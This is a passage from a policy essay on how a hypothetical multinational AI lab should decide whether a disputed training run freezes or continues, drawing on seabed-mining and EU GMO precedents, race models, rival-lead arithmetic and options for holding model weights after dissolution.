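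This is a good argument against objections about money, because a member can't fairly refuse to pay its share halfway through when its budget becomes tight. It is weaker against objections about danger, because the members approved the plan based on a forecast that has turned out to be wrong. A member that agreed to one model has not agreed to a more capable successor, even if the same run produces both.

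The eager founders can reply that voting for a training run means accepting some surprises. A lab could state in advance what range of results its members accept. Suppose the plan says that the finished model should complete between 20% and 40% of the tasks in a standard test of hacking skill. If the checkpoint scores 35%, the members are getting what they agreed to, and the consent argument supports continuing. If it scores 60%, the result is outside what they agreed to and the argument no longer applies. Without a stated range, the members have to argue about what they would have agreed to.

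Consent also weakens with time. A 120-day run will usually end under the governments that approved it, but "continue" can mean starting new runs of the same size or following a planned growth path for years. In those later years, the lab would be training models that nobody could have described when the members voted, and some of the ministers who voted would be out of office. Treaties often bind later governments, but a government that joins a treaty consents to something much more general than a particular run.

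### Who can hold the project hostage

Under a freeze, any one of the four objectors could end the stoppage by changing its vote, at least if there are also enough equity votes. A government with no real safety concern could therefore join the objectors and ask for more chips on its territory in exchange for changing its vote. Under a continue rule, it would gain nothing by withholding its vote.

This argument is strongest when decisions need unanimity, because then any member can hold the lab hostage. In the invented lab, the US or any four founders can keep the chips off under a freeze rule, but the same groups can keep them on under a continue rule. Even if eight founders became convinced that the run was dangerous, the US could still finish it by voting against a stop. The default only determines whether a stubborn government can block work or keep it going. The risk of hostage-taking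 comes mainly from the voting thresholds, so a lab that worries about one stubborn government should change those.

It also determines which mistakes the lab makes. In the model of voting by Bostrom and colleagues, each founder has a 16% chance of mistaking a harmful run for a beneficial one, or the reverse. If any decision needs the US and five other founders, the results are as follows:

| Default | Harmful run goes on | Beneficial run stops |
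|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Less than 0.1% | 18% |
| Continue | 18% | Less than 0.1% |

If the US judges wrongly, the result is wrong whatever the other eight founders think, and this accounts for about 16 of the 18 percentage points. Since the two error rates are equal, the better default depends on how likely beneficial and harmful runs are and how much is at stake in each. If 90% of disputed runs are beneficial, letting work continue does less damage unless a harmful run loses more than nine times what a beneficial one gains. The loss probably stays below that threshold in a dispute about the budget, but this is much harder to believe when the dispute is about a model that might help someone shut down a power grid.

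The table also shows the weakness of relying on members to react to new evidence. Under continue, a frightening test result has no effect unless it persuades enough governments to act before the run ends. Members who like the plan don't have to explain the result or even attend the meeting. They have little reason to negotiate, which is why switching from freeze to continue moved a quarter of the deal's value to the eager side in the earlier bargaining example. Supporters of continue can answer that these members still have to work with the objectors afterwards and will want their votes on the next run. That gives the objectors some influence, but only over later decisions.

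### Who will pay for a lab that can be stopped

Suppose a member pays $100 million towards a run. It expects benefits worth $150 million if the run finishes and $40 million if a dispute ends it early. Paying makes sense if the chance of an early end is below 45%. If the finished run would bring only $120 million, the limit falls to 25%. Even a moderate risk of deadlock can therefore deter members, especially if the benefits are modest.

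By the same calculation, a cautious member may stay out of a lab that it can't stop. If it sees a 2% chance of a disaster in which it would lose $3 billion, its expected benefits fall from $150 million to $87 million, so it shouldn't invest $100 million. A continue rule therefore attracts money mainly from governments that see more benefit than danger. In Forethought's draft, the US would be by far the largest investor, so a lab that wanted only to raise money would probably choose continue, though losing its cautious members would make it much less of a joint project.

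There may be better ways to reassure investors. The lab could require members who block a run to pay for the idle chips. These cost $4.8 million a day, so each of the four objectors would owe $1.2 million a day, or $108 million for a 90-day stoppage. A government that was only bluffing would probably drop its objection fairly soon. One that feared a disaster might pay, although a rich country could afford to do so more easily than a poor one.

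### The victims of a stop

A freeze can delay cures and leave known flaws in models that people are using. It also hurts states that promised not to train frontier models themselves, since they have no alternative if the joint lab stops. The skill that alarmed the objectors could also help the members' own security staff find and repair weaknesses before criminals exploit them. Developers outside the lab would also gain ground during a freeze.

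These are good reasons to reject the idea that stopping is neutral, but they don't show that continuing is better. A finished model can also harm people, and somebody still has to weigh that harm against the harm to those who lose out if work stops. The argument is strongest for maintaining and repairing useful services, and weakest for training a much more capable model whose benefits are still a guess. For example, if the security staff can already use the checkpoint to find weaknesses, they may not need the second half of the training run.

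### A rule for getting past a deadlock at sea

Governments have tried something like a continue rule for mining the deep seabed. The International Seabed Authority, which has more than 170 member states, controls mineral activities on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. It has given companies and states contracts to explore, but they need further approval to mine. It has been working on the rules for mining since 2011, according to Blanchard's *Nauru and Deep-Sea Minerals Exploitation* (2021). The Authority's 36-member Council must adopt the rules by consensus, so a single objection can block them, as the legal scholar Pradeep Singh explained in DSM Observer's *Interview with Pradeep A. Singh* (2022).

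The two-year rule is meant to get around such an objection. It appears in the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), which changed the seabed provisions of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. A state whose company intends to apply to mine can ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the application. Blanchard reports that the US and other developed countries apparently asked for this provision to protect states that were ready to mine, although the US never joined the convention.

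The comparison with a half-finished training run is inexact, because the rule would let new work begin rather than let existing work continue. But in both cases, members can no longer block an activity just by failing to agree.

Another provision of the 1994 agreement favours approval even more strongly. If the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission recommends a mining plan, the Council normally has 60 days to decide, and the plan is approved if it doesn't. Rejecting the plan takes two thirds of the Council and a majority in each of its four voting groups. Three of those groups have only four members, so two states in one of them could save a plan that the other 34 opposed. But if the Commission recommends against a plan, or makes no recommendation, approval takes two thirds of the Council. The Commission, which now has 41 members, decides by simple majority, so a narrow vote among its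 experts can determine whether a plan's supporters or its opponents need two thirds.

### From Nauru's request to an American permit

On 25 June 2021, the Pacific island state of Nauru became the first country to use the two-year rule. It sponsored Nauru Ocean Resources Inc (NORI), whose Canadian parent was about to become The Metals Company. According to Blanchard, Nauru argued that the technology had advanced, that investors needed certainty, and that seabed metals could support renewable energy and help developing countries recover from the pandemic. The African Group, which represents African members of the Authority, thought two years was probably too short to agree on how to share the profits and expected the request to weaken the system.

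The deadline passed on 9 July 2023 without any rules. In March, the Council had already adopted a much softer reading of what should happen next, under which it must consider an application but can decide whether to approve it provisionally (International Seabed Authority, 2023). It also stated that commercial mining shouldn't take place without rules. The Council couldn't agree on whether it could postpone considering an application, or on what should happen between provisional approval and a contract.

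In July, the International Seabed Authority noted that nobody had applied and set a new aim of adopting the rules during its 2025 session. In a separate decision, it postponed the disputed questions about the two-year rule. If an application arrived, the Council would return to those questions before the Commission finished its review.

Singh had defended a similar reading a year earlier in the DSM Observer interview. Singh said the rule was meant for an impasse in which a few states were blocking everyone else, whereas members in 2022 were still negotiating seriously. When the interviewer suggested that this reading might defeat the rule's purpose, Singh replied that a small number of states shouldn't dictate how things proceed. Supporters had justified the two-year rule by the same principle, but Singh was applying it to Nauru, which had triggered the deadline for everybody.

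The episode is also a problem for the argument from prior consent. Most members had accepted the two-year rule when they joined, and its wording fairly clearly favours approval, but many of them weren't willing to let it work that way when the time came.

The 2025 session ended with the text still full of disputed wording, according to IISD's *ISA Council to Engage in Intersessional Work on Deep-Sea Mining Code*. The Metals Company's American subsidiary had already announced in March 2025 that it would apply to mine under US law instead. The following month, President Trump ordered officials to speed up such permits. In July 2026 the US told the Authority that it had received applications but approved none, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

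The US had moved closer to approval by the autumn. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration certified the company's exploration application, and conservation groups sued on 30 September, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). On 9 November, the company said it expected a decision by mid-December on both an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

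*The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) argues that customary international law requires the US to prevent pollution and assess environmental effects before mining, even if it bypasses the Authority. But if the US does bypass the Authority, the Authority's members can't stop the mining by refusing to agree on rules.

For exploration, the default is much closer to letting work continue. Under the 1994 agreement, the Council has to extend an exploration contract, for up to five years at a time, if the holder tried in good faith to finish its preparations but couldn't for reasons beyond its control. NORI's contract came up for extension in July 2026, during an inquiry into whether it had broken its obligations and a lawsuit by NORI against the Authority. Greenpeace said that NORI's data had informed its sister company's application to the US. The Council still extended the contract. Several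 governments insisted that the extension didn't prejudge the inquiry, which is fair, but NORI kept its right to explore while the doubts were unresolved.

### Did the deadline bring agreement closer?

Nauru's request affected the timetable. The Authority adopted a work plan to finish the rules by July 2023, and the Council later produced a single draft of all of them and went through it twice. Some of this would have happened anyway. Blanchard points out that work had been progressing steadily and that the Authority had hoped to finish in 2020, before the pandemic slowed it down. The Council also had to spend time debating what the two-year rule meant, including months of informal talks and two webinars.

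Five years after the request, there was still no agreement. The Authority had promised to finish the rules by the end of 2026, but observers thought they were far from ready, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). Negotiations will continue into 2027, according to *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026), a report from RIFS, a German sustainability institute. The number of countries calling for a moratorium or precautionary pause had reached 46 by July 2026. Nauru's request may have pushed some governments to take sides, though growing environmental concern could also explain the increase.

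My best guess at the reason the deadline had so little force would be wrong if someone had actually applied.

Nobody did, so the Council never had to choose between approving a mine and openly defying the treaty. The cautious states could interpret the threat in a way that weakened it, and the company most eager to mine found a government outside the Authority that might offer it better terms. In practice, the freeze on mining stayed in place.

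This history gives the investment argument some support. In July 2026, the chair of the Legal and Technical Commission reported that many contractors were spending significantly less than they had projected, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The contractors blamed the missing rules. They have an interest in saying so, but The Metals Company's shares also rose 13% on the morning it announced the expected date of the US decision. A default in favour of approval evidently did little to reassure investors when nobody knew whether the Council would honour it.

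An equally vague rule at an AI lab might have the opposite effect and let work continue. No one can legally mine under the Authority until the Authority signs a contract, so doubts about the two-year rule prevented mining. But a training run on day 60 is already under way, and it would finish while the members spent two months debating what "continue" meant.

### Approvals that few governments vote for

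A continue rule also lets a government accept a run without voting for it. The European Union's approvals of genetically modified (GM) crops show how attractive that can be. After a scientific assessment, the European Commission proposes a decision and the member states vote. Accepting or rejecting the proposal takes a qualified majority, currently 15 of the 27 states with at least 65% of the EU's population. If neither side gets one, the states vote again in an appeal committee. If there is still no qualified majority either way, the Commission decides.

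The Commission has normally approved crops imported for food and animal feed. It acknowledged in 2015 that it had been adopting these approvals without a qualified majority since the current system began in 2004, although the law treated this as an exception.

Growing the crops in Europe has been more contentious. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 member states opposed a GM maize called 1507, five supported it and four abstained, but the 19 didn't have enough weighted votes to reject it. The Commission could then have approved it but held off, and another round of voting in 2017 also ended without a qualified majority. Between those votes, in 2015, the EU allowed states to ban cultivation on their own territory. Seventeen banned it everywhere, and Belgium and the UK banned it in some regions. A joint lab couldn't offer its members the same option, because a dangerous model wouldn't stay in the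 countries that had voted for it.

The default gave governments little reason to change their positions on GM food. The voting record doesn't prove that it made them less willing to compromise, since they were already divided. But a government whose farmers depended on imported GM soya could abstain or vote no to please its voters, and the farmers would still get their feed. The Commission complained that it was taking the blame for decisions that states had avoided. In 2017 it proposed to ignore abstentions in the appeal committee and to publish how each country voted.

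In the hypothetical lab, a founding government with doubts about the training run could abstain on the motion to stop it. Abstaining would help the training run continue as much as voting against the motion would, but if the finished model later caused harm, the government could truthfully tell its parliament that it had never voted to continue.

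## Pressure from AI developers outside the lab

Five founders of the invented lab want to finish the run partly because they don't expect developers elsewhere to wait. Whether this is a good reason depends on how far behind the lab those developers are, how fast they are progressing and what would happen if they overtook it.

### How long a lead lasts

Let L be the lab's lead over its nearest rival, in months of work at the lab's normal pace. A freeze lasts T months, and during it the rival works at v times that pace. The rival also gains s months by stealing the lab's work or reading what it publishes. The lab is still ahead when it restarts if:

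L − vT − s > 0

With a lead of 6 months and s = 1, the lab can stop for up to 5 months if v = 1 but only 2.5 months if v = 2. The table shows the longest possible freeze for other leads, again with s = 1.

| Lead | v = 0.5 | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months | 2 months | 1 month | 2 weeks |
| 6 months | 10 months | 5 months | 2.5 months | 5 weeks |
| 12 months | 22 months | 11 months | 5.5 months | 12 weeks |

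A freeze that stops only the large training runs uses up the lead more slowly. If smaller research still moves the lab forward at half its normal pace, the gap closes by v − 0.5 months each month, where v is the rival's pace relative to the lab's normal pace. At v = 1, a five-month lead would last ten months instead of five. If the rival is faster than the lab, some of the lead would be lost even without a freeze. At v = 2, the rival would overtake the lab after five months even if the lab never stopped.

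AI that speeds up AI research raises v. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. If the pace of research doubles everywhere after the lab has built up its six-month lead, a rival that gets the full benefit covers the same ground in three months, while a frozen lab gets no benefit. A rival with worse models should get less of a speed-up, unless it can use the lab's. So a frozen lab that sells access to its best model to help pay for its idle chips might be speeding up its rivals' research.

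The calculation is most likely to go wrong on s, the time rivals gain from the lab's own work. Published papers and departing staff might give them a month or two. But a rival that steals the weights of the lab's best model catches up immediately, so s equals L, the lab's whole lead, and even a very short freeze leaves the lab with no lead. Good security therefore matters more than a slightly shorter freeze. A freeze may also make theft harder, because engineers can disconnect a saved checkpoint from the network but can't do that to a run in progress.

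### Whether being overtaken matters

Losing the lead would disappoint the lab's investors, but it makes the world more dangerous only if the rival is less careful or would use its model more harmfully. Suppose the lab's finished model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and the rival's has a 15% chance. If the lab stays frozen and the rival finishes, the risk is 15%. If the lab finishes first and this somehow stops the rival, the risk is 10%. But if the rival finishes anyway, the chance of at least one disaster rises to 23.5%, assuming the two risks are independent.

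With these numbers, finishing the run is safer only if it has at least a 63% chance of stopping the rival. The eager founders would have to explain how that would happen. A lead might let them negotiate a halt or build defences before the rival's model arrives, but having the better model wouldn't by itself make anyone else switch off their chips. The argument that others will build it anyway therefore supports continuing only if the founders also have a plan for using the lead.

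### How far behind the rivals are

The nearest foreign rivals of a US-led lab would be Chinese companies. Several groups regularly estimate how far behind they are. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models, and published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) after Z.ai, a Chinese company, released that strong open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has compared open-weight models with the best closed ones on hacking tasks.

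| Comparison | Estimated lag |
|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 behind American models, spring 2026 (CAISI) | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 behind American models, June 2026 (CAISI) | 6 months overall, 4 months on hacking |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones on hacking, mid-2026 (UK AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
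| Open-weight models behind closed ones since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Time for a Chinese company to catch up if only the US paused, 2025 (Scher and colleagues) | About 6 months |

The estimate by Scher and colleagues is near the middle of the range, so it still looks like a reasonable measure of the gap. It probably overstates how long a pause could last, because it predates the speed-up that Amodei described and because theft could also help a rival catch up sooner.

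The gap may have been narrowing. UK AISI's internal tests had earlier put open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind on hacking. But in November 2026, Ahmed reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

Other measures show almost no gap. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). The index used Arena scores (Rogelberg, 2026), which come from people comparing different models' answers. People may struggle to tell two good answers apart even when one model is much better at long or difficult tasks.

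Converting test scores into months adds another uncertainty. Epoch AI's four-month lag for open-weight models corresponds to 8 points on its index. But according to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points would take almost seven months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, also differ by about 8 points. At v = 1 and s = 1, the same 8 points could therefore justify a freeze of three months, six months or more than seven, depending on which conversion is used.

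### Chip suppliers, front-runners and latecomers

A lab whose members control the supply of chips can slow its rivals. Forethought's plan includes the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany among its nine founding members because the semiconductor industry depends on them. The plan would cut countries off from AI-related trade if they refused to stop frontier training.

The benefit is limited because rivals keep the chips they have. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that China had the equivalent of 231,000 H100s in October 2025, more than twice as many chips as the invented lab has. Their projections imply that spending on the leading training run grows about 2.4-fold a year. If better methods also make each unit of computation three times as effective each year, the frontier advances about 7.3-fold a year. A rival that couldn't buy more chips would advance only threefold a year, which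 gives v = 0.55. A lab with a six-month lead could then stop for about nine months instead of five.

This assumes that the embargo works. Forethought leaves Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, out of the founding group to make China more likely to join, so the lab would need Taiwan's cooperation as a non-member. But if the four objectors included some of the supplier countries, they could offer tighter export controls in exchange for a longer freeze, which would address the eager founders' main worry.

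For a lab that leads without such a monopoly, the nearest rival might be an American company rather than a Chinese one. Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If L = 2, s = 1 and v = 1, the lab can stop for only a month. Forethought's ban on unapproved frontier training runs by members would stop those companies from competing with the lab, so the length of a freeze would then depend on the lab's lead over China. The ban may therefore do more to make a freeze feasible than any of the lab's own emergency rules.

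A middle-power lab would be behind the frontier even before a freeze. Abecassis and colleagues put the EU's share of global AI computing capacity at 5%, compared with 75% for the US and 15% for China. If such a lab got within two months of the frontier and then froze for two months, it would be four months behind at v = 1, roughly level with open-weight models that anyone can download for free. Its members would have gained little for their money, and some might consider national programmes.

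But a freeze at a latecomer's lab wouldn't give anyone else the lead, because other developers are already ahead. The members could also learn from developers who had trained similar models earlier. If those models had shown the same hacking skill months ago, the result on day 60 would be easier to explain. The harm from a long freeze would mainly be dependence on foreign AI. Abecassis and colleagues warn that a country can't count on catching up by copying, because frontier states may stop companies from releasing the weights of their most capable models.

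### Buying enough lead to pause

Forethought suggests making the lab's training runs 3 to 10 times larger than they would otherwise be, so that it gets far enough ahead to slow down at crucial moments. If the frontier advances 7.3-fold a year, a run three times larger gives a lead of about 6.6 months, and one ten times larger about 14 months. A leading run is projected to cost $1.1 billion in 2026, so these would cost $3.3 billion and $11 billion. Forethought expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade and thinks spending ten times that would be politically very difficult, so it wants the project to start soon.

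A larger training run also brings dangerous capabilities sooner. If the lab reaches them 6.6 months early and then freezes for 6.6 months, it gains no time overall, and some of the time for safety work comes after the dangerous model exists instead of before. This may still be worthwhile if Bostrom is right that researchers learn much more once they can study the system itself. Forethought accepts that the plan would speed up AI, but thinks the added control, including the ability to stop and start, justifies it.

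But a deadlocked lab lacks control. If the default is to continue and the members can't agree to stop, they will have spent billions of dollars to reach the danger sooner without using the time they gained. The idea fits much better with a default freeze, or with a pause that the members approve before the run begins.

### What race models add

The lead arithmetic shows when a rival catches up, but not how the pressure affects safety before then. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this with several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a weaker team can win by choosing a lower safety level. A winner with a safety level of 0.6 has a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of causing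 a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level is:

leader's safety = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

Here Δ is the difference in capability between the top two teams. Suppose Δ = 0.3, e = 0.5 and the leader plans a safety level of 0.8. To win, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below 0.5, which gives it an expected payoff of almost 0.5. Holding back gives it only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it cuts its safety, and the leader has to lower its own in response. The cuts stop when the leader's safety reaches 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, because the runner-up then expects 0.3 whether it competes or not.

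If a freeze halves Δ to 0.15, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 70%. A freeze can therefore make the lab more reckless afterwards even if nobody overtakes it. Halving enmity would exactly cancel the effect. The published formulas also give the average chance of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
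|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Disaster becomes more likely in every column as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. The risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is behind has more reason to take risks. The percentages mean little, since nobody knows μ or e for real AI developers. A joint lab would presumably reduce the risk by merging several teams into one, a step Armstrong and colleagues recommended.

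The model leaves out the main purpose of a freeze, because teams choose their safety level once and can't make an AI safer by spending more time on it. It also assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, developers who ignore safety move faster but risk a setback that hits only them, so a cautious lab could regain the lead after a reckless rival's accident. The harm might be limited to one developer after a scandal or a failed product, but not after an AI takes down power grids in several countries.

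Later models differ on whether fear of a disaster slows anyone down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), both sides race however large the catastrophe would be. Each would suffer the same loss whoever caused it, so only the fear of coming second affects their choice. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises, two firms choose how fast to advance. They race endlessly if the risk is low, but not if it is high.

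Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a moderate pace, which seems to contradict the finding that ignorance is safest. Their result probably applies better to a freeze, because a frozen lab decides month by month whether to stay frozen and needs to know whether its rivals have slowed down too.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports experimental evidence that competitors develop AI less safely when they fall behind. If governments react the same way, members that lose their lead during a freeze may be less careful when they resume development than they were before it.

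### Matching, spying and sabotage

The value of v depends partly on what the lab does, although the arithmetic treats it as a fact about rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and disputes the common view that each side's best choice is to race whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Both the US and China expressed concern about AI's risks in September 2026, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

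If Chinese developers matched the pause, the lead that matters would be over the next-closest actor, which Scher and colleagues think would probably need a couple of years to catch up. At v = 1 and s = 1, the longest freeze the lead allows would grow from 5 months to about 23.

A freeze caused by deadlock, however, gives foreign governments little reason to match it, because the lab's members would still disagree and work could restart as soon as one objector gave in. A pause that members had voted for, with stated terms and inspections, would be easier to trust. Forethought's draft adds to the problem by making it a major decision whether a non-member is in good standing and so receives benefits. A rival could stop its own training and then find that the deadlocked members could not agree on its reward.

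Espionage becomes more tempting as the lab's lead grows, since there is more to steal. Forethought hopes that sharing benefits with non-members will reduce their wish to steal or race, but concedes that involving more governments could make security harder. A long freeze adds the risk that bored or frustrated staff will take what they know to a rival, so s may rise with T.

A rival that wanted to sabotage the lab might attack its data centres. Forethought lists cyberattacks and even military strikes among the threats countries could make if the US tried to build AGI alone. If the default were to freeze, the rival could keep the lab stopped much more easily, just by keeping the four objectors from changing their minds, perhaps with a trade deal or a campaign that exaggerates the danger. If the default were to continue, it would need to win over two more founders, including the US, to stop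 the lab.

Members might also consider sabotaging a rival to protect their lead. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues allows for disrupting the development of superintelligence if sanctions and other pressure fail. A broad coalition led by the US and China might be able to do this without serious retaliation, but a lab of nine allies that attacked China's data centres would risk a war and probably end any chance of a matching pause.

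### A freeze that ends when a rival comes close

One compromise is to freeze by default but switch to continue if the estimated lead falls below a set level. With a six-month lead, s = 1 and a threshold of two months, work would resume after three months at v = 1, or six weeks at v = 2. The rule limits what the eager founders can lose, so they might accept a freeze they would otherwise reject. It might also discourage rivals from exploiting the pause, because they would know the lab would restart if they got close.

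One objection is that members would argue about the estimate instead of the model. In spring 2026, a founder that preferred Stanford's index could have claimed that there was no lead and that a freeze should never begin. A founder that preferred CAISI's eight-month figure could have defended a five-month freeze at v = 1 and s = 1, even with a two-month threshold.

Events that summer showed how quickly such an estimate can change. On 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model called Kimi K3. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the 6 to 12 month lead that had reassured American policymakers might have collapsed. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, compared with 28.5 for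 the best American models. In 41 tests of attacking browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best American models averaged 20 successes.

If the invented lab had been frozen that July, the eager founders could have demanded a restart on the first day and had the chips running before the test results arrived. The results wouldn't have settled the question anyway, because the institutes didn't estimate Kimi K3's lag in months and based their overall estimate for the model on a single benchmark. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain the model's weakness at hacking. If so, its better results on other tasks might be weak evidence of how fast Moonshot could advance without American models to copy.

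Testers can download open-weight models but not a model that a rival keeps secret, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing tends to promote secrecy. To assess secret models, members would have to rely on intelligence agencies. The US would probably have the best information, but it wants the run to continue, so the objectors would have good reason to distrust its information. A rival that preferred a frozen lab could also hide its progress to stay above the threshold.

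Members could reduce these problems by naming the tests and testers in the treaty and updating the estimate every few months, before anyone knows which dispute it will decide. They would still need a rule for when the testers disagree. If the freeze lasts until the testers agree that a rival is close, the objectors can block the switch. If the freeze ends unless the testers agree that the lead is safe, the founders eager to continue can force the switch.

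The four objectors want to know why a half-trained model is so good at breaking into computers, and even a perfect estimate of a rival's progress wouldn't explain that. The switch would also restart the lab's work when its lead was smallest, which in the model by Armstrong and colleagues is when the leader takes the fewest precautions.

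## What dissolving the lab would do

If the invented lab dissolved on day 60, its members would no longer have to agree about the training run. Each government would decide for itself what to do with whatever it still had. Forethought's draft treaty has no clause on dissolution, so what each government ended up with would depend mostly on where the lab's assets were.

### Chips, staff and promises

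Chips stay where they stand, because nobody can easily force a government to ship tens of thousands of them abroad. The draft puts half the computing power in the United States, which in the invented lab means 50,000 chips. If the other eight founders host equal shares of the rest, each has 6,250. Suppose every founder also leaves with a copy of the day-60 checkpoint. The second half of the run would then take:

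| Who carries on | Chips | Days to finish |
|---|---|---|
| The whole lab, if it had continued | 100,000 | 60 |
| The five eager founders together | 75,000 | 80 |
| The US alone | 50,000 | 120 |
| The four objectors together | 25,000 | 240 |
| One founder other than the US | 6,250 | 960 |

If the five eager founders formed a new lab straight away, dissolution would delay the run by about 20 days, and the objectors would lose their votes. Moving work between sites would lengthen the delay, but the US could shorten it by adding some of the many chips it has outside the lab. So for the objectors, dissolving the lab and handing out copies could be worse than letting the run continue.

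Staff are even harder to divide. Forethought proposes contracting the work out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so most researchers would still have the same employer after a break-up. A treaty can require them to return documents, but they would still remember which training methods worked. In the 1970s the metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor on a joint European uranium project and took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. That project was still running at the time, whereas a break-up would send many people home at once.

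The ban on training above 10^27 operations would end with the treaty unless a clause kept it in force. The lab's nine members would also lose their treaty right to buy frontier chips. Non-members in good standing gave up frontier training in return for a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. With the lab gone, nobody would owe them any of this, and they would have little reason to keep forgoing frontier training.

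### Four ways to deal with the weights

Under Forethought's draft the lab itself owns its models, so a treaty has to name who inherits them. There are four main options.

| Treatment | Who gains | Frontier programmes that could follow | What members can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy for every member | Members with many chips, and small members that paid little | Up to nine, though few members could afford to keep training | That each copy is complete |
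| The host keeps them | The host | One, plus any that other members start from scratch | Who has the official copy |
| Deletion | Developers outside the lab | None at first, then any that members start again | The destruction of particular drives |
| Sealed custody | Whoever can later get enough holders to open the seal | None from this checkpoint while the seal holds | That the stored file is intact |

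Giving each of the nine member governments a copy of the model would make theft more likely, even though it looks fair. If each government independently had a 5% chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, there would be a 37% chance that at least one copy was stolen. Small members could run the model even if they couldn't afford to train it further, so all nine governments would have a tool unusually good at breaking into computers.

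Leaving the weights with the host limits the number of copies. But in a lab spread over nine countries, every founder is a host, so the treaty would have to name one. The obvious choice is the US, but the kill switches and split encryption in Forethought's plan are meant to prevent the US from controlling the weights alone. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI might gain enough advantage to dominate the world. If that is even partly right, giving the weights to one member could matter more than everything else in the settlement.

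Deletion favors members with more chips, because they can recover faster. The US would need 120 days to repeat the first half of the run on its 50,000 chips, while an average founder other than the US would need 960. Both would probably be quicker the second time, because their staff would know what to avoid.

The hardest thing to verify under any of these options is that nobody has an extra copy. Engineers can show that two files are identical by comparing their short digital fingerprints, and inspectors can watch a machine shred a drive, but neither check rules out that someone copied the file earlier. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model fits on one large hard drive, so even a search of every member's territory could miss a copy.

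### A key in nine pieces

Sealed custody needs a way to stop any one government from opening the file. The lab can encrypt the checkpoint with a key, which is a very large number, and give each founder a share of that key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a standard method for splitting a key this way in 1979.

In the simplest version, any two holders can recover the key. Say the key is 7. The lab picks a line that has height 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each of three holders one point on it, (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Two holders can draw the line through their points and find its height at x = 0, which is 7. One point alone is useless, because lines through it can reach x = 0 at any height.

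To require six holders, the lab uses a curve instead:

y = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

It chooses the five a's at random and gives each of the nine founders one point. Six points determine the curve, but five leave every possible key equally likely. (Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that the size of a share gives nothing away.)

Each of the nine founders holds one share, and opening the file takes six. Any four founders can block access, because the other five are one share short. The file can still be opened if three shares are lost, but if a fourth is lost, nobody can ever open it. The four objectors could therefore delete the sealed checkpoint without a vote by destroying their own shares.

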